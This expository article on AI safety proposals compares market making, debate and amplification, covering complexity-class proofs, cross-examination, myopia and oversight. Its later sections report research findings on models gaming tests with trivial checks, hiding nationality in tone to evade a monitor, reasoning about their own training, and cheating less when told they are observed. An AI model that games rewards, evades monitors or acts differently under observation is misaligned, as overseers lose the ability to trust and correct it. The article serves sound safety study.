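| List in dispute | Claimed total | True total | Claimed split |
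|---|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers | 90 | 80 | 45 + 45 |
| 5, 11, 7, 12 | 45 | 35 | 16 + 29 |
| 7, 12 | 29 | 19 | 7 + 22 |

The debater has now claimed that the last number is 22, and the judge can see that it is 12. If a total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half must also be wrong, so an honest opponent always has a wrong half to pick. Eight numbers take three splits and a million take about 20, because the number of splits grows with the logarithm of how many numbers there are. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the primes below 2ⁿ, where the judge finishes by checking whether a single number is prime.

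Market making in its plain form is much slower. The adversary can show the judge that 3 + 14 = 17, then that 17 + 8 = 25, and so on, but this takes seven arguments for eight numbers and 999,999 for a million. It can't save time by claiming that the second half adds up to 35, because the judge can't check the claim and has no other reason to believe it. In a debate, the judge has some reason to believe a claim that the opponent doesn't challenge. The adversary in market making has no opponent, and a judge who accepted its unsupported claims would end up believing whichever one came last.

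Shah concluded from this that, with a transcript of t arguments, the predictor in market making at best learns what the judge would think after reading the t most relevant ones. Debate should lead to the answer the judge would reach after inspecting a whole tree of arguments, whose size grows exponentially with t. The methods differ because a debate judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments, while a judge in market making has to work out the right answer from the arguments given. Shah put debate in the complexity class PSPACE and market making in NP. He thought this made market making less competitive, since it would be weaker than debate with transcripts of the same length and take more resources to train with longer ones.

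### Citing the predictor

Hubinger replied that one argument is enough if the adversary may quote the predictor's answers to other questions. In his version, the judge ignores everything except arguments of two forms:

- This list contains one number, so its sum is that number.
- This list adds up to z, because the predictor's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

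The proof that a settled predictor must then be right is by induction on the length of the list. For a list with a single number, only the first form applies. If the predictor gave any other number, the adversary could move its forecast by pointing to the one in the list, so the forecast wouldn't be settled. For a longer list, the proof assumes that the predictor is right about every shorter one. The two halves are shorter, so x and y are correct. Because the judge can check the addition, the adversary can argue only for the true total. It could therefore move any forecast except the true total, so a settled predictor must be right about the longer list too.

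For the eight numbers, the adversary's whole argument is that the predictor predicts sums of 45 and 35 for the two halves, and that these add up to 80. The judge's rule also prevents the instability in the coin example, because every argument the judge accepts leads to the same total.

The rest of the work happens during training. The answer for eight numbers depends on the answers to 14 smaller questions: two about halves, four about pairs and eight about single numbers. The answer for a million numbers depends on about two million. The predictor has to be right about all of them, although it may be able to generalise from a sample. Hubinger suggested that training could use subquestions some percentage of the time, perhaps choosing those where it would help most.

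Shah accepted that, in the limit, this version could solve any computable problem, provided the judge trusts the predictor's quoted answers and this trust doesn't break the training.

### From sums to any computation

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* applies the same technique to computation in general, using the Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, then follows fixed rules to write a new symbol, change its internal state and move the head by at most one cell. Eventually it stops and either accepts ("yes") or rejects ("no").

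A problem in EXP may take an exponential number of steps and fill an exponential length of tape, so the judge can't read the tape. Hubinger has the judge consider two kinds of small question instead:

- What state is the machine in after i steps, and what symbol is under its head?
- What symbol is j cells from the head after i steps?

The adversary can justify an answer to the first kind of question by quoting three of the predictor's answers about the previous step: the state with the symbol under the head, the symbol just to the left and the symbol just to the right. The judge knows the machine's rules and can check that one step leads from these to the claimed result. For the second kind, the judge works out which way the head moved. The symbol is the one the same cell held a step earlier, unless the head has just written over it. Every answer therefore depends on answers about an earlier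 step, back to step 0, where the judge knows the machine's starting configuration. To settle the original question, the adversary names a step at which the quoted answers show the machine about to accept or reject.

The judge has to be able to read the numbers i and j. A run of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would take far longer than the age of the universe, but the number of its last step has only 302 digits. An exponential number of steps needs only a polynomial number of digits. The distance j is no harder to write down, because the head can't have moved more cells than there have been steps. If a computation takes more than exponentially many steps, the step numbers become too long for the judge to read, so this proof goes no further than EXP.

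To reach R, Hubinger adds pointers. A pointer is a short reference to a text of any length, which can itself contain pointers. This lets the judge handle the entire tape without reading it. The tape on each side of the head is a chain of cells, each pointing to the next, so the judge carries out one step by changing one symbol and following one link. The judge accepts either an argument that the machine stops at the next step with a certain answer, or an argument that the next step leads to a certain state and tape, from which the predictor forecasts a certain answer.

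This time the induction is on the number of steps remaining. If the predictor is right whenever the machine has fewer than k steps to go, it must also be right with k steps to go, because the judge can check one step and rely on the predictor for the rest. Every problem in R has a machine that always stops, so the count always reaches zero. Shah adds, in summarizing the result, that it requires pointers nobody can tamper with. The judge looks at only a small part of the tape and relies on the rest staying unchanged.

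In both proofs, the judge already knows a program that would solve the problem and lacks only the time to run it, as with adding up a long list. The tenant's lease is different because nobody has a program that reaches the correct reading of clause 31 through individual steps a reader could check.

### When the quoted answers are wrong

A predictor early in training will get many of the small questions wrong. Suppose it answers 29 for the list 7, 12. The adversary can then quote 16 and 29 to argue that the last four numbers add up to 45. Once the predictor has learned that, the adversary can quote 45 and 45 to argue that all eight add up to 90, the same figures the dishonest debater used earlier. Both additions are correct, so the judge accepts them, and training moves the predictor towards 90. Shah objected to letting the judge rely on the predictor for this reason, since the judge would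 give feedback as though a garbage answer were correct, and the predictor would learn from it.

Training on the small questions as well fixes this. When training reaches the list 7, 12, the adversary can quote the two single numbers, and the predictor learns to answer 19. The next time the last four numbers come up, it learns 35, and after that it learns 80 for the full list. The predictor learns correct answers one level at a time, with three levels above the single numbers for a list of eight and about 20 for a list of a million. The steps that debate takes within each transcript become stages of training in market making.

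A limited judge can work up to harder questions only if every question rests on smaller ones. Shah described a case where two questions rest on each other instead. Suppose the predictor's answers include 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8. Both are false, but each follows from the other by a valid rearrangement, so the adversary can support either one by citing the predictor's answer on the other. Anyone would notice the mistake in sums this short. With much longer equations, a judge might be able to check the rearrangement but not the equations. If the judge hears only arguments of this kind, the predictor will have settled on two false answers.

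Amplification has the same weakness, as another of Shah's examples shows. A person asked for 100 + 100 might ask a helper for 2 × 100, and that helper might ask another for 100 + 100. If the last helper says 150, everyone above repeats it, however long the chain is. Hubinger agreed and added that when circular questions allow HCH several self-consistent sets of answers, whatever selects among them could have a lot of power over the result. Debate has some protection, because an opponent can point out a circular argument if the circle fits in the transcript.

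Hubinger thought that a judge could, at least in theory, rule out circles for any computable claim. Shah said that real judges wouldn't manage it, and compared Hubinger's view to saying that a person could in theory write down a reward that captures everything they want.

Another commenter defended the scheme by arguing that people will usually find the argument from simpler cases more convincing. Suppose the adversary has persuaded the judge of a false sum by citing the predictor's total for a longer list and subtracting. In the next round, it gains by correcting itself. It can say that the last number is 12, that the predictor gives 143 for all the others, and that the total is therefore 155. A judge who knows that a half-trained predictor is more reliable on simpler questions should prefer this argument, and correct answers would then tend to spread from easy cases to harder ones. Shah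 also thought circles might not matter much in practice, because there are many ways to argue for a true claim, and a false answer would survive only if all of them failed in the same direction. He and Hubinger both wanted to see experiments.

The commenter conceded that the defence is much less natural where nothing marks one question as simpler than another, and Shah said this was his main point. The lease is an example. How generously to read the exit clause depends partly on how much freedom the parties meant the tenant to have, and the best evidence of that may be the exit clause itself. A lawyer can reason sensibly about both questions together, but neither is a simpler version of the other. Most questions people would want to use a scheme like this for are probably more like the lease than the list.

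### The updated list

Hubinger's original list placed only market making in EXP and put basic amplification in PSPACE with debate. A commenter then sketched a proof that amplification also reaches EXP, by having the person ask helpers what a given cell of the tape holds at a given time. Hubinger had already been adapting his own proof in the same way, and he published the result on 22 July 2020 with help from Sam Eisenstat. The questions about steps and cells stay the same. The only difference is that amplification has no adversary to name the step at which the machine stops, so the person calculates an upper limit on the running time and asks what state the machine is in at that point. This works because a machine that has stopped stays in its final state.

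The same change also moved two related schemes up. In approval-based amplification, a person who can consult the model scores its answers. In recursive reward modelling, a reward model learns from the judgments of a person whom the AI assists, and the AI then trains on that reward. The proof carries over because in both schemes the person can score an answer by how close it is to the one they would have given in ordinary amplification. In the table, "weak" HCH means that people pass each other only ordinary text, while "strong" HCH also lets them pass pointers.

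| Class | Schemes proved to access it |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a human's answers |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Market making; amplification with weak HCH; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Market making with pointers; amplification with strong HCH |

Market making therefore has no advantage over amplification by this measure, and its advantage over debate comes largely from differences in the schemes' rules. The judge in the PSPACE proof for debate doesn't consult any model, whereas the proofs for market making and amplification depend on quoted answers. Without those quotations, market making falls back to NP, the class Shah gave it. Debate rises to NEXP if debaters have access to copies of each other, as they do in cross-examination. Each result is also only a lower bound, and Hubinger notes that a scheme could turn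 out to be stronger than listed, though it shouldn't be weaker.

### What holds only at the optimum

All of these results describe a perfectly trained model. One commenter argued that this undermines them as evidence of safety. If no physical machine can solve problems outside P in practice, and a scheme's ideal model would solve such problems, then nobody can build that model, and safety arguments about it don't apply to anything developers could build. Hubinger agreed with the gist but didn't think it was necessarily bad news for a scheme. He thought it meant that developers need a further guarantee that holds away from the optimum.

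Shah read the classes as an analogy for how a scheme amplifies a weak ability into a stronger one. He pointed out that they describe people badly if taken literally, since he could solve a small enough case of an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP) but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. He still thought the exercise worthwhile, just as he would trust a learning algorithm more if it had a proof of convergence under ideal conditions. But he found Hubinger's proofs less persuasive than the original one for debate, because they have the judge simulate a Turing machine, which isn't how he expected any of these schemes to work. In the debate proof, two sides narrow down a disagreement, which is also why people hope that debate will reward honesty.

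Later research on debate has focused on the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls too strong. In the example of the list of numbers, debate needs only 20 splits for a million numbers because an opponent with unlimited computing power knows which half is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers an opponent who doesn't know which sub-claim is wrong and has to challenge one at random.

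Its main example is a claim that holds if most papers in a field support it. If a debater says that two-thirds of the papers do when most do not, at least one-sixth of all the papers must be wrongly counted as support, so a random pick from the supposed supporters exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. If the debater says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrongly counted paper could reverse the conclusion, and a random pick might find it only one time in 50. The paper's protocol makes a debater lose for relying on an argument this sensitive. If the debater avoids such arguments, the protocol catches a false claim with a probability of at least ρ⁻ᵈ, where ρ is the highest sensitivity allowed (4 in the first case and 50 in the second) and d is the number of levels.

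A sum is right only if both halves are right, which gives a sensitivity of 2. With log₂ N levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a false total is 1/N, or one in a million for a million numbers. An opponent who has to guess would therefore need about as many attempts as there are numbers, and debate would lose its advantage over adding them in order. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do substantially better on the same breakdown of a problem if it treats human judgment as a black box. Nobody seems to have done this analysis for market making, but the difficulty looks similar. If one of the two million quoted answers is wrong and the adversary can't tell which, training can find it only by luck.

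Even with ideal models, the single-argument transcript now appears to save the judge less reading than it appeared to in 2020. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits of the debate the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. One debater writes out every step of the judge's checking procedure, the other names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the procedure is a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to learn which gate the opponent named and three to check it. This proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether real debaters could achieve anything similar.

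### A judge nobody can write down as a formula

Irving has said he thinks R is unlikely to be the right result for market making. One test he applies to such claims is whether they relativise, meaning they still hold when everyone involved can consult the same black box. The UK AI Security Institute, where Irving works, explained the reason for this test in a June 2025 post. A human judge is in effect a black box, because we can ask people questions but can't write their judgment out as a circuit or rearrange it as an equation.

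Some of the most famous results in complexity theory fail this test. For example, a single model, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof rewrites the problem as arithmetic, so that "x and y" becomes x × y and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The judge then tests the model's claims at random values, most of which are neither 0 nor 1. A formula can be evaluated at these values, but a person can only say what follows if a witness is honest or dishonest, not what follows if the witness's honesty equals 17. *How to Avoid Debate*, which begins the study of single-model proofs for AI safety, likewise explains that earlier results don't carry over directly because they fail when the computation consults human judgment or an outside source such as the web.

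Two competing debaters can still reach PSPACE with a black-box judge, because they only ask the judge about definite claims. The standard proof for NEXP uses two cooperating models that can't communicate with each other, and it doesn't work with a black-box judge. Cross-examination between competing debaters does reach NEXP with such a judge.

Hubinger's proofs also seem to pass. The judge checks one step of a computation at a time, and if that step consults the black box, so can the judge. The institute's post lists pointers, an idea it credits to Christiano, as a way for competing debaters to handle problems of unlimited size in front of such a judge. It calls that part of the theory "silly" for another reason, that no computer has unlimited memory. A pointer into unlimited memory would have to be unlimited in length, so the judge couldn't read it.

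Irving suspects that other obstacles would bring market making down to a smaller class, though he says he has no formal model of them. The one he names is the limited supply of human data, which the existing analysis leaves out. The proof for R assumes that a judge's answers are available for questions about every step of a computation of any length. Irving thinks it might be more useful to restate the scheme with a realistic limit on those answers and find out which class it reaches. He thinks ranking schemes by class matters because people are unreliable, and a scheme that reaches a higher class should, other things being equal, give them more help in noticing what is wrong with a model.

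## Guarding against lying and deceptive models

The complexity results assume that training works perfectly. In practice, the adversary may learn to lie to the judge, and the predictor may learn a goal of its own and behave well only until the developers deploy it. *AI safety via market making* proposes cross-examination to catch the adversary's lies, and oversight during training to stop either model from becoming deceptive.

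### Questioning a saved copy

In cross-examination, every argument comes with a saved copy of the adversary as it was when it wrote that argument. In a later round, the adversary can question the copy and look for contradictions in its answers. It can also use transparency tools, which reveal part of what a model is computing, to look for signs that the argument was a lie. Hubinger took both features from a version of debate he had described a month earlier.

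Suppose the forecast in the lease example is 0.45, and the adversary invents a letter in which the landlord agrees to an early exit. The judge can't check this, and the forecast rises to 0.80. In the next round, the adversary runs the saved copy several times and asks each run for the letter's date and contents. The answers conflict, so the judge disregards the letter, the forecast returns to 0.45, and the adversary earns 0.35 for exposing the lie.

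But the adversary also received a reward of 0.35 for the lie, and if it maximizes only its reward for the current round, exposure in the next round won't deter it. A debater caught lying may lose the whole debate, so the threat of exposure can deter it directly. In market making, the deterrent has to work through the predictor's forecast. Once the predictor has learned that the adversary will expose claims of this kind, its forecast stays near 0.45 after the lie, and the adversary gets no reward for lying.

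Cross-examination requires a later round to expose the lie, so a lie in the final round of a fixed-length exchange would go unquestioned. It also requires a questioner that can catch the liar, even though both are versions of the same model. Hubinger claims only that cross-examination discourages lies that will get caught, and he hopes that all of them will be. He also suggested it as a remedy for Shah's example of the two large numbers passed off as a random sample, where a later adversary could ask the copy how it chose them. Cross-examination adds less against omissions, because the adversary can correct a one-sided argument about clause 12 just by citing clause 31.

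### Putting a person's verdict into the loss

Cross-examination does nothing to stop the predictor from becoming deceptive, and the predictor is the model that people will use. Hubinger therefore adds a term to its loss. During training, a person examines the predictor for signs that it is optimizing for more than its current step, and their assessment determines the added term. The person can consult the predictor, so the developers would have to train it on a variety of questions about overseeing models. Hubinger adds a similar term to the adversary's loss, and the predictor again helps the overseer. If this works, it also stops the adversary from revealing its information in small pieces.

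Hubinger hopes that oversight will improve along with the predictor. A better predictor can more accurately forecast what a person would conclude about a model after hearing all the relevant arguments, which is what an overseer wants to know. The aim is to penalise longer-term planning as soon as it appears, because a predictor that had already become deceptive could mislead the overseer into thinking nothing was wrong.

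### One step or one episode

The main safety advantage Hubinger claims for market making over debate is in what the overseer has to look for. A debater has to plan, because the judge's verdict covers the whole debate, but it must not care about other debates, or it could become deceptively aligned. Debate therefore needs per-episode myopia. An overseer would find plenty of legitimate planning in a good debater and would have to show that none of it extended past the current debate, which Hubinger thinks would be very difficult.

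Market making requires only per-step myopia. Neither model has a legitimate reason to pursue rewards across several steps, so the overseer only has to detect whether a model plans across steps at all, not how far ahead it plans.

It may still be hard to tell whether the predictor or the adversary is choosing its output for the sake of later rewards, because both have to reason about later rounds anyway. The predictor forecasts what the judge will believe at the end, so it has to work out what the adversary will argue and how the judge will respond. The adversary benefits from the same foresight, since it earns its reward by moving that forecast. An overseer who looked inside either model might therefore find several rounds of moves and replies even if the model was only forecasting them.

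A drawback of market making is that it has two models to align, while debate and amplification each have one. The adversary's goals matter even though the developers discard it, because it writes the arguments that the judge reads, and the judge's answers train the predictor. The benefit of having two models is that the predictor can act as an overseer independent of the adversary. Hubinger concedes that developers could also add an independent overseer to debate, so he considers per-step myopia the most significant difference.

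Gho and colleagues use "myopic" for agents that are blind to past information, and say that this prevents long-term scheming. This differs from Hubinger's use of the term, because a model with no memory of earlier rounds can still plan for later ones, and Hubinger's adversary reads the whole transcript.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A predictor can also cause trouble if its forecast influences the answer that determines its loss. Suppose the judge sees the forecast and trusts it enough to adopt it as the answer. The predictor's loss is then 0.693 if it states 0.50, 0.199 if it states 0.95, and zero if it states 1, so it does best by claiming certainty, whatever the lease's terms. The influence and the reward both occur within a single step, so looking for plans that span several steps wouldn't reveal the problem.

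Hubinger acknowledges in a footnote that, for this reason, prediction isn't inherently myopic. He wants the predictor to behave like a counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. One way to train such a model is to hide some of its forecasts at random and score only the hidden ones, so that it can't improve its score by influencing people.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes two ways a predictor might learn to use its influence even though ordinary training doesn't directly reward this. The predictor might search for the forecast with the best expected score, taking its own influence into account. Or it might learn from past data, which its forecasts couldn't affect, and then generalise badly to a setting where its forecasts do affect the outcome.

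In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 90% would be too high because it triggers the extra care, and a forecast of 20% would be too low because it doesn't. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that these patients don't get the extra care, and 90% of them die. A counterfactual oracle would forecast 90%, so the staff would give the extra care and most of the patients would live.

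The staff could instead ask what would happen under each treatment. This removes the forecast's direct effect on the outcome, but the predictor can still influence which treatment they choose. Hudson illustrates this with an older example in which one action has a 50% chance of a good result and another has a 25% chance. An honest predictor leads people to choose the first action and gets an expected log score of −0.69. If the predictor instead claims the first action has only a 20% chance, people choose the second. That action's outcome is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to −0.56.

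Hudson proposes using two predictors and giving each its own score minus the other's. Steering people towards a more predictable action no longer helps, because it raises both scores equally. For each action, people use the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one predictor says 20% for the first action and the other honestly says 50%, people still choose the first action, and the dishonest predictor ends up 0.22 behind. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition makes honesty optimal while letting people always take the action they prefer.

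Hudson tested the idea on a small simulated problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded influence. A single predictor became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results levelled off early. Zero-sum training avoided both problems. The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and nobody has yet shown that the method works in a realistic setting.

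A simpler precaution in market making is to keep the predictor's forecasts about the current question from the judge. In Hubinger's complexity proofs, the adversary quotes the predictor only on other questions. A predictor with per-step myopia has no incentive to distort those answers, because each question has its own loss. Its forecast on the current question could still influence the judge through the adversary's choice of argument.

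This precaution doesn't work for oversight, where a person may ask the predictor about itself. If the overseer relies on its answer, a forecast that they will find nothing wrong makes that outcome more likely. Hiding the answer would avoid this but also deprive the overseer of the predictor's help.

### Experiments with one-step training

The best evidence that one-step training can change a model's behaviour comes from myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at a later step also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. MONA reinforces each step only for its own reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The model can therefore learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

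In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the rewrites. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA version didn't use nationality and scored about as well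 as was possible without it.

These results support part of Hubinger's plan. If training doesn't reward a model for the later effects of its actions, the model is less likely to learn strategies that span several steps. The two language-model tasks each had only two steps, but a third experiment, in a simple grid world, gave a similar result over more steps. The agent was meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in a second box for another reward, but the MONA agent did not.

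However, one-step training doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that tells users what they already believe, which their method can't prevent. A misleading argument in market making is also a single step, and the adversary earns its reward for it immediately.

The source of the reward matters too. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers rewarded each summary based on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The trained model learned to signal nationality to the copy, even though it was still trained on one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem if it supplied the overseer's estimate. Traders might notice the hidden signal and forecast a good result without anyone telling the overseer why. The adversary in market making is also rewarded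 based on a forecast of this kind. If a phrasing would sway the judge without the judge noticing, a good predictor will account for it, and the adversary will be rewarded for using it.

The paper also warns that when the reward includes an oversight term based on a monitor's verdict, ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to evade the monitor, much as weak antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The loan task shows that a model can get around a monitor, but not that the monitor taught it to. The model used nationality while incurring almost no penalties. But in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still avoided them. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training.

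Also, one-step training removes only one reason for a model to plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may have acquired a character of its own, which could lead it to pursue strategies this training doesn't reward. Hubinger's plan needs someone to check for that.

### Models that think about their own training

Evidence from 2026 suggests that such a check would find something in some current models. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) reported on transcripts they had reviewed at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce its actions and make similar ones more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding how to act, although nobody had prompted it to and the tests didn't mention training.

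A deceptively aligned model needs this kind of reasoning to protect its goals from training. GLM-5.3 appeared to think it was protecting the goals its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could preserve bad goals in the same way. Their best guess is that, during reinforcement learning, the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about what would earn a reward.

OpenAI found similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some of OpenAI's examples, the model reasons about how training might favour one forecast over another, which is troubling in a predictor. In separate work, OpenAI found that models' reasoning about tests and rewards could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

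These models show that a capable model can start to consider effects beyond the current episode without anyone intending it. They weren't trained to be myopic, so they don't show that myopia is impossible. Hubinger expected developers to build both the predictor and the adversary by fine-tuning existing language models, so an overseer who planned to catch long-term reasoning when it first appeared might find it already present when training begins.

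Watching how a model behaves may not be enough to detect deception. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

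Hubinger's overseer would instead use transparency tools to look inside the model. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on safety uses that could be useful within 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team considers these tools too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes.

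Market making needs a reliable answer about whether a model is pursuing rewards beyond the current step, not a full explanation of the neural network, so the move towards narrower tools suits it in that respect. But the oversight term requires more of a tool than monitoring does, because it trains the model on the tool's output. If the tool misses some forms of planning, people fail to notice them in either case, but using it to help set the loss also makes training favour them.

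## Compared with debate and amplification

Like market making, debate and amplification need oversight to guard against deceptive models. They differ from market making in the judge's task and in the answer the trained model learns to give.

### One question in three schemes

Suppose the tenant asks how soon they can leave the flat. This time, the landlord has only promised by email to consider an early exit, so clause 31 still suspends the right to leave under clause 12 for the first year. The correct answer is "after a year".

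In a debate, the first debater answers "after a year" and the second answers "after six months", citing clause 12. The first replies by citing clause 31, the second cites the email, and the first points out that a promise to consider something isn't consent. The second has no reply and resigns, so the judge only has to decide what one email means.

In amplification, the person asks one copy of the model which clauses let a tenant leave early. They ask a second copy whether anything restricts clause 12, and a third whether the landlord has consented. The person works out the answer, "after a year", from the replies.

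In market making, the adversary cites clause 12, then clause 31, then whatever else would change the forecast. The judge reads all of this, works out how it fits together and writes an answer.

| | Debate | Amplification | Market making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's task | Pick the winner | Split the question and combine the replies | Read the arguments and write an answer |
| Training rewards | Winning | Matching the person's combined answer | Forecasting the judge's answer (predictor); moving the forecast (adversary) |
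| Target | The answer that can beat any rival | The answer HCH would give | The judge's answer after every relevant argument |
| Model kept | The debater, for its opening answer | The model that imitates the person and their helpers | The predictor |

The predictor also gives its answer in a different form from the debater. Suppose that, after hearing everything, 60% of judges would write "after a year", 30% "after six months" and 10% "not before the lease ends". A debater does best with these judges by opening with "after a year" every time. A predictor that samples from its distribution, as language models usually do, would give one of the other two answers 40% of the time. Developers could instead have it report the most likely answer, or the whole distribution so that the tenant could see how much people disagree.

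### Two positions or all of them

Hubinger argues that market making has an advantage over debate on open-ended questions because its judge hears every position that might be convincing, not just the best two. He therefore expects its answers to be at least as useful as debate's.

This understates the case for debate, because training prepares the first debater for many more positions than any one judge hears. In the vacation example, Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can rank any two destinations, the first debater wins only by opening with the best one, since otherwise the second debater names a better one. With twenty possible destinations, the opening answer must be able to beat nineteen rivals, though the judge hears only one of them. Hubinger had described debate in similar terms a month before he proposed market making, writing that the first debater would learn to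 defend whichever position was most likely to win.

Market making relies on the same kind of threat. A transcript of ten arguments can't cover twenty destinations, so most of them affect the forecast only because the adversary would argue for them if that would move it. Evidence for a third position also remains available in a debate, since either debater can cite it if it helps their case.

Market making might still do better if the judge's preferences are circular. Suppose a judge who hears two sides at a time prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii, and Hawaii to Alaska. The second debater can beat whatever the first one names, so training gives the first debater no reason to favour any of the three. A judge who heard the case for all three together might notice the circle and resolve it.

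Market making may also be better than debate at weighing many small points. Irving and colleagues want a debate to follow a single line of argument, and a debater who switches to another one loses. Their judge therefore never hears that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer. Missing these points does no harm if the passport settles the matter, but one destination might be best because it is slightly better in ten ways, and a market-making judge could hear about all of them.

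These cases seem too narrow to support a general advantage, and debate isn't limited to two sides, since Irving and colleagues also describe versions with more debaters. In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger repeated that he didn't hold the claim very strongly. He was mainly interested in getting a similar result from a scheme that suits myopic models.

### What the judge has to work out

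As Shah objected, market making is harder for the judge, who has to work out the answer instead of picking the better argument. In the lease debate, the judge could pick the right winner without fully understanding how clauses 12 and 31 fit together, because the debaters ended up disagreeing only about the email. A market-making judge who misunderstands the clauses will write down the wrong answer, and the predictor will learn to forecast it.

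Hubinger splits the competitiveness of a scheme into two parts. A scheme has training competitiveness if a team ahead of its rivals could use it without losing its lead, and performance competitiveness if the finished model could do the work people want from advanced AI. Shah's argument implies that market making cannot have both.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose a conclusion rests on 1,024 facts and a person needs two minutes to check each step. A debate that halves the area of dispute in every round takes ten rounds, or 20 minutes. If the adversary has to prove everything to the judge, combining two items at a time, it needs 1,023 arguments, which take 34 hours to check. For 10,000 training questions, people would spend about 340,000 hours checking these proofs, compared with 3,300 hours for the debates. Developers could limit the transcript to ten arguments,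 but the predictor would then learn what people believe after seeing about 1% of the facts.

If the adversary can quote the predictor, a single argument is enough, but it rests on 2,046 smaller questions. Checking them all would take 68 hours, twice as long as reading the full transcript. Market making can save time only by training on a sample of these questions and reusing the learned answers, since one answer can support many conclusions. Amplification requires a similar amount of work. Debate avoids most of this work because the opponent picks out the part worth checking, but only if the opponent knows where the error is.

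A model can also stand in for the person some of the time. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict debate verdicts. They think it could be weaker than the debaters, because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. In amplification, the model itself can replace the person on some questions, perhaps those where it is most confident. The predictor in market making already stands in for the judge between rounds, but it is also the model that training is meant to produce. It has to anticipate the arguments, whereas a model that predicts debate verdicts can read them.

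Hubinger thought market making seemed more competitive than amplification by imitation. He didn't say why, but his earlier overview suggests a reason. In it, he warned that a tree of people may be unable to reproduce the flashes of insight that some hard problems might require. In market making, an adversary could supply an idea that no person would have had, and the judge would only need to follow it.

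### How close it comes to amplification

Once the adversary can quote the predictor, a person does nearly the same job in market making as in amplification. To add up the eight numbers from the earlier example, a person in amplification asks the model for the sum of each half and adds the two answers. In market making, the adversary presents the same two sums and the judge checks the addition.

Let Amp(M) stand for a person who answers questions with the help of a model M. Amplification has reached its target when, for every question Q:

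M(Q) = Amp(M)(Q)

The model then already gives the answer that the person would reach by consulting it. If H(Q, x) is the judge's answer after reading an argument x, a settled predictor in one-argument market making satisfies:

M(Q) = H(Q, x) for the argument x that the adversary would choose

When x quotes the model's answers to the same subquestions the person would have asked, the two conditions are the same, so *Weak HCH accesses EXP* could reuse the market-making judge's strategy for amplification almost unchanged.

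The remaining difference is that the person chooses the subquestions in amplification, while a model chooses them in market making. That model is rewarded for changing the forecast, and it might find a better way to split up the question than a person would, or a more misleading one.

Amplification also has a known ideal limit, HCH. Because HCH consists only of people, researchers can assess it without knowing anything about the model that will imitate it. Hubinger hopes that developers could make HCH safe by controlling what those people do. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* explained that such a limit is useful because anyone who trusts HCH can extend that trust to a scheme that approximates it. HCH is well defined only if there are no circular questions.

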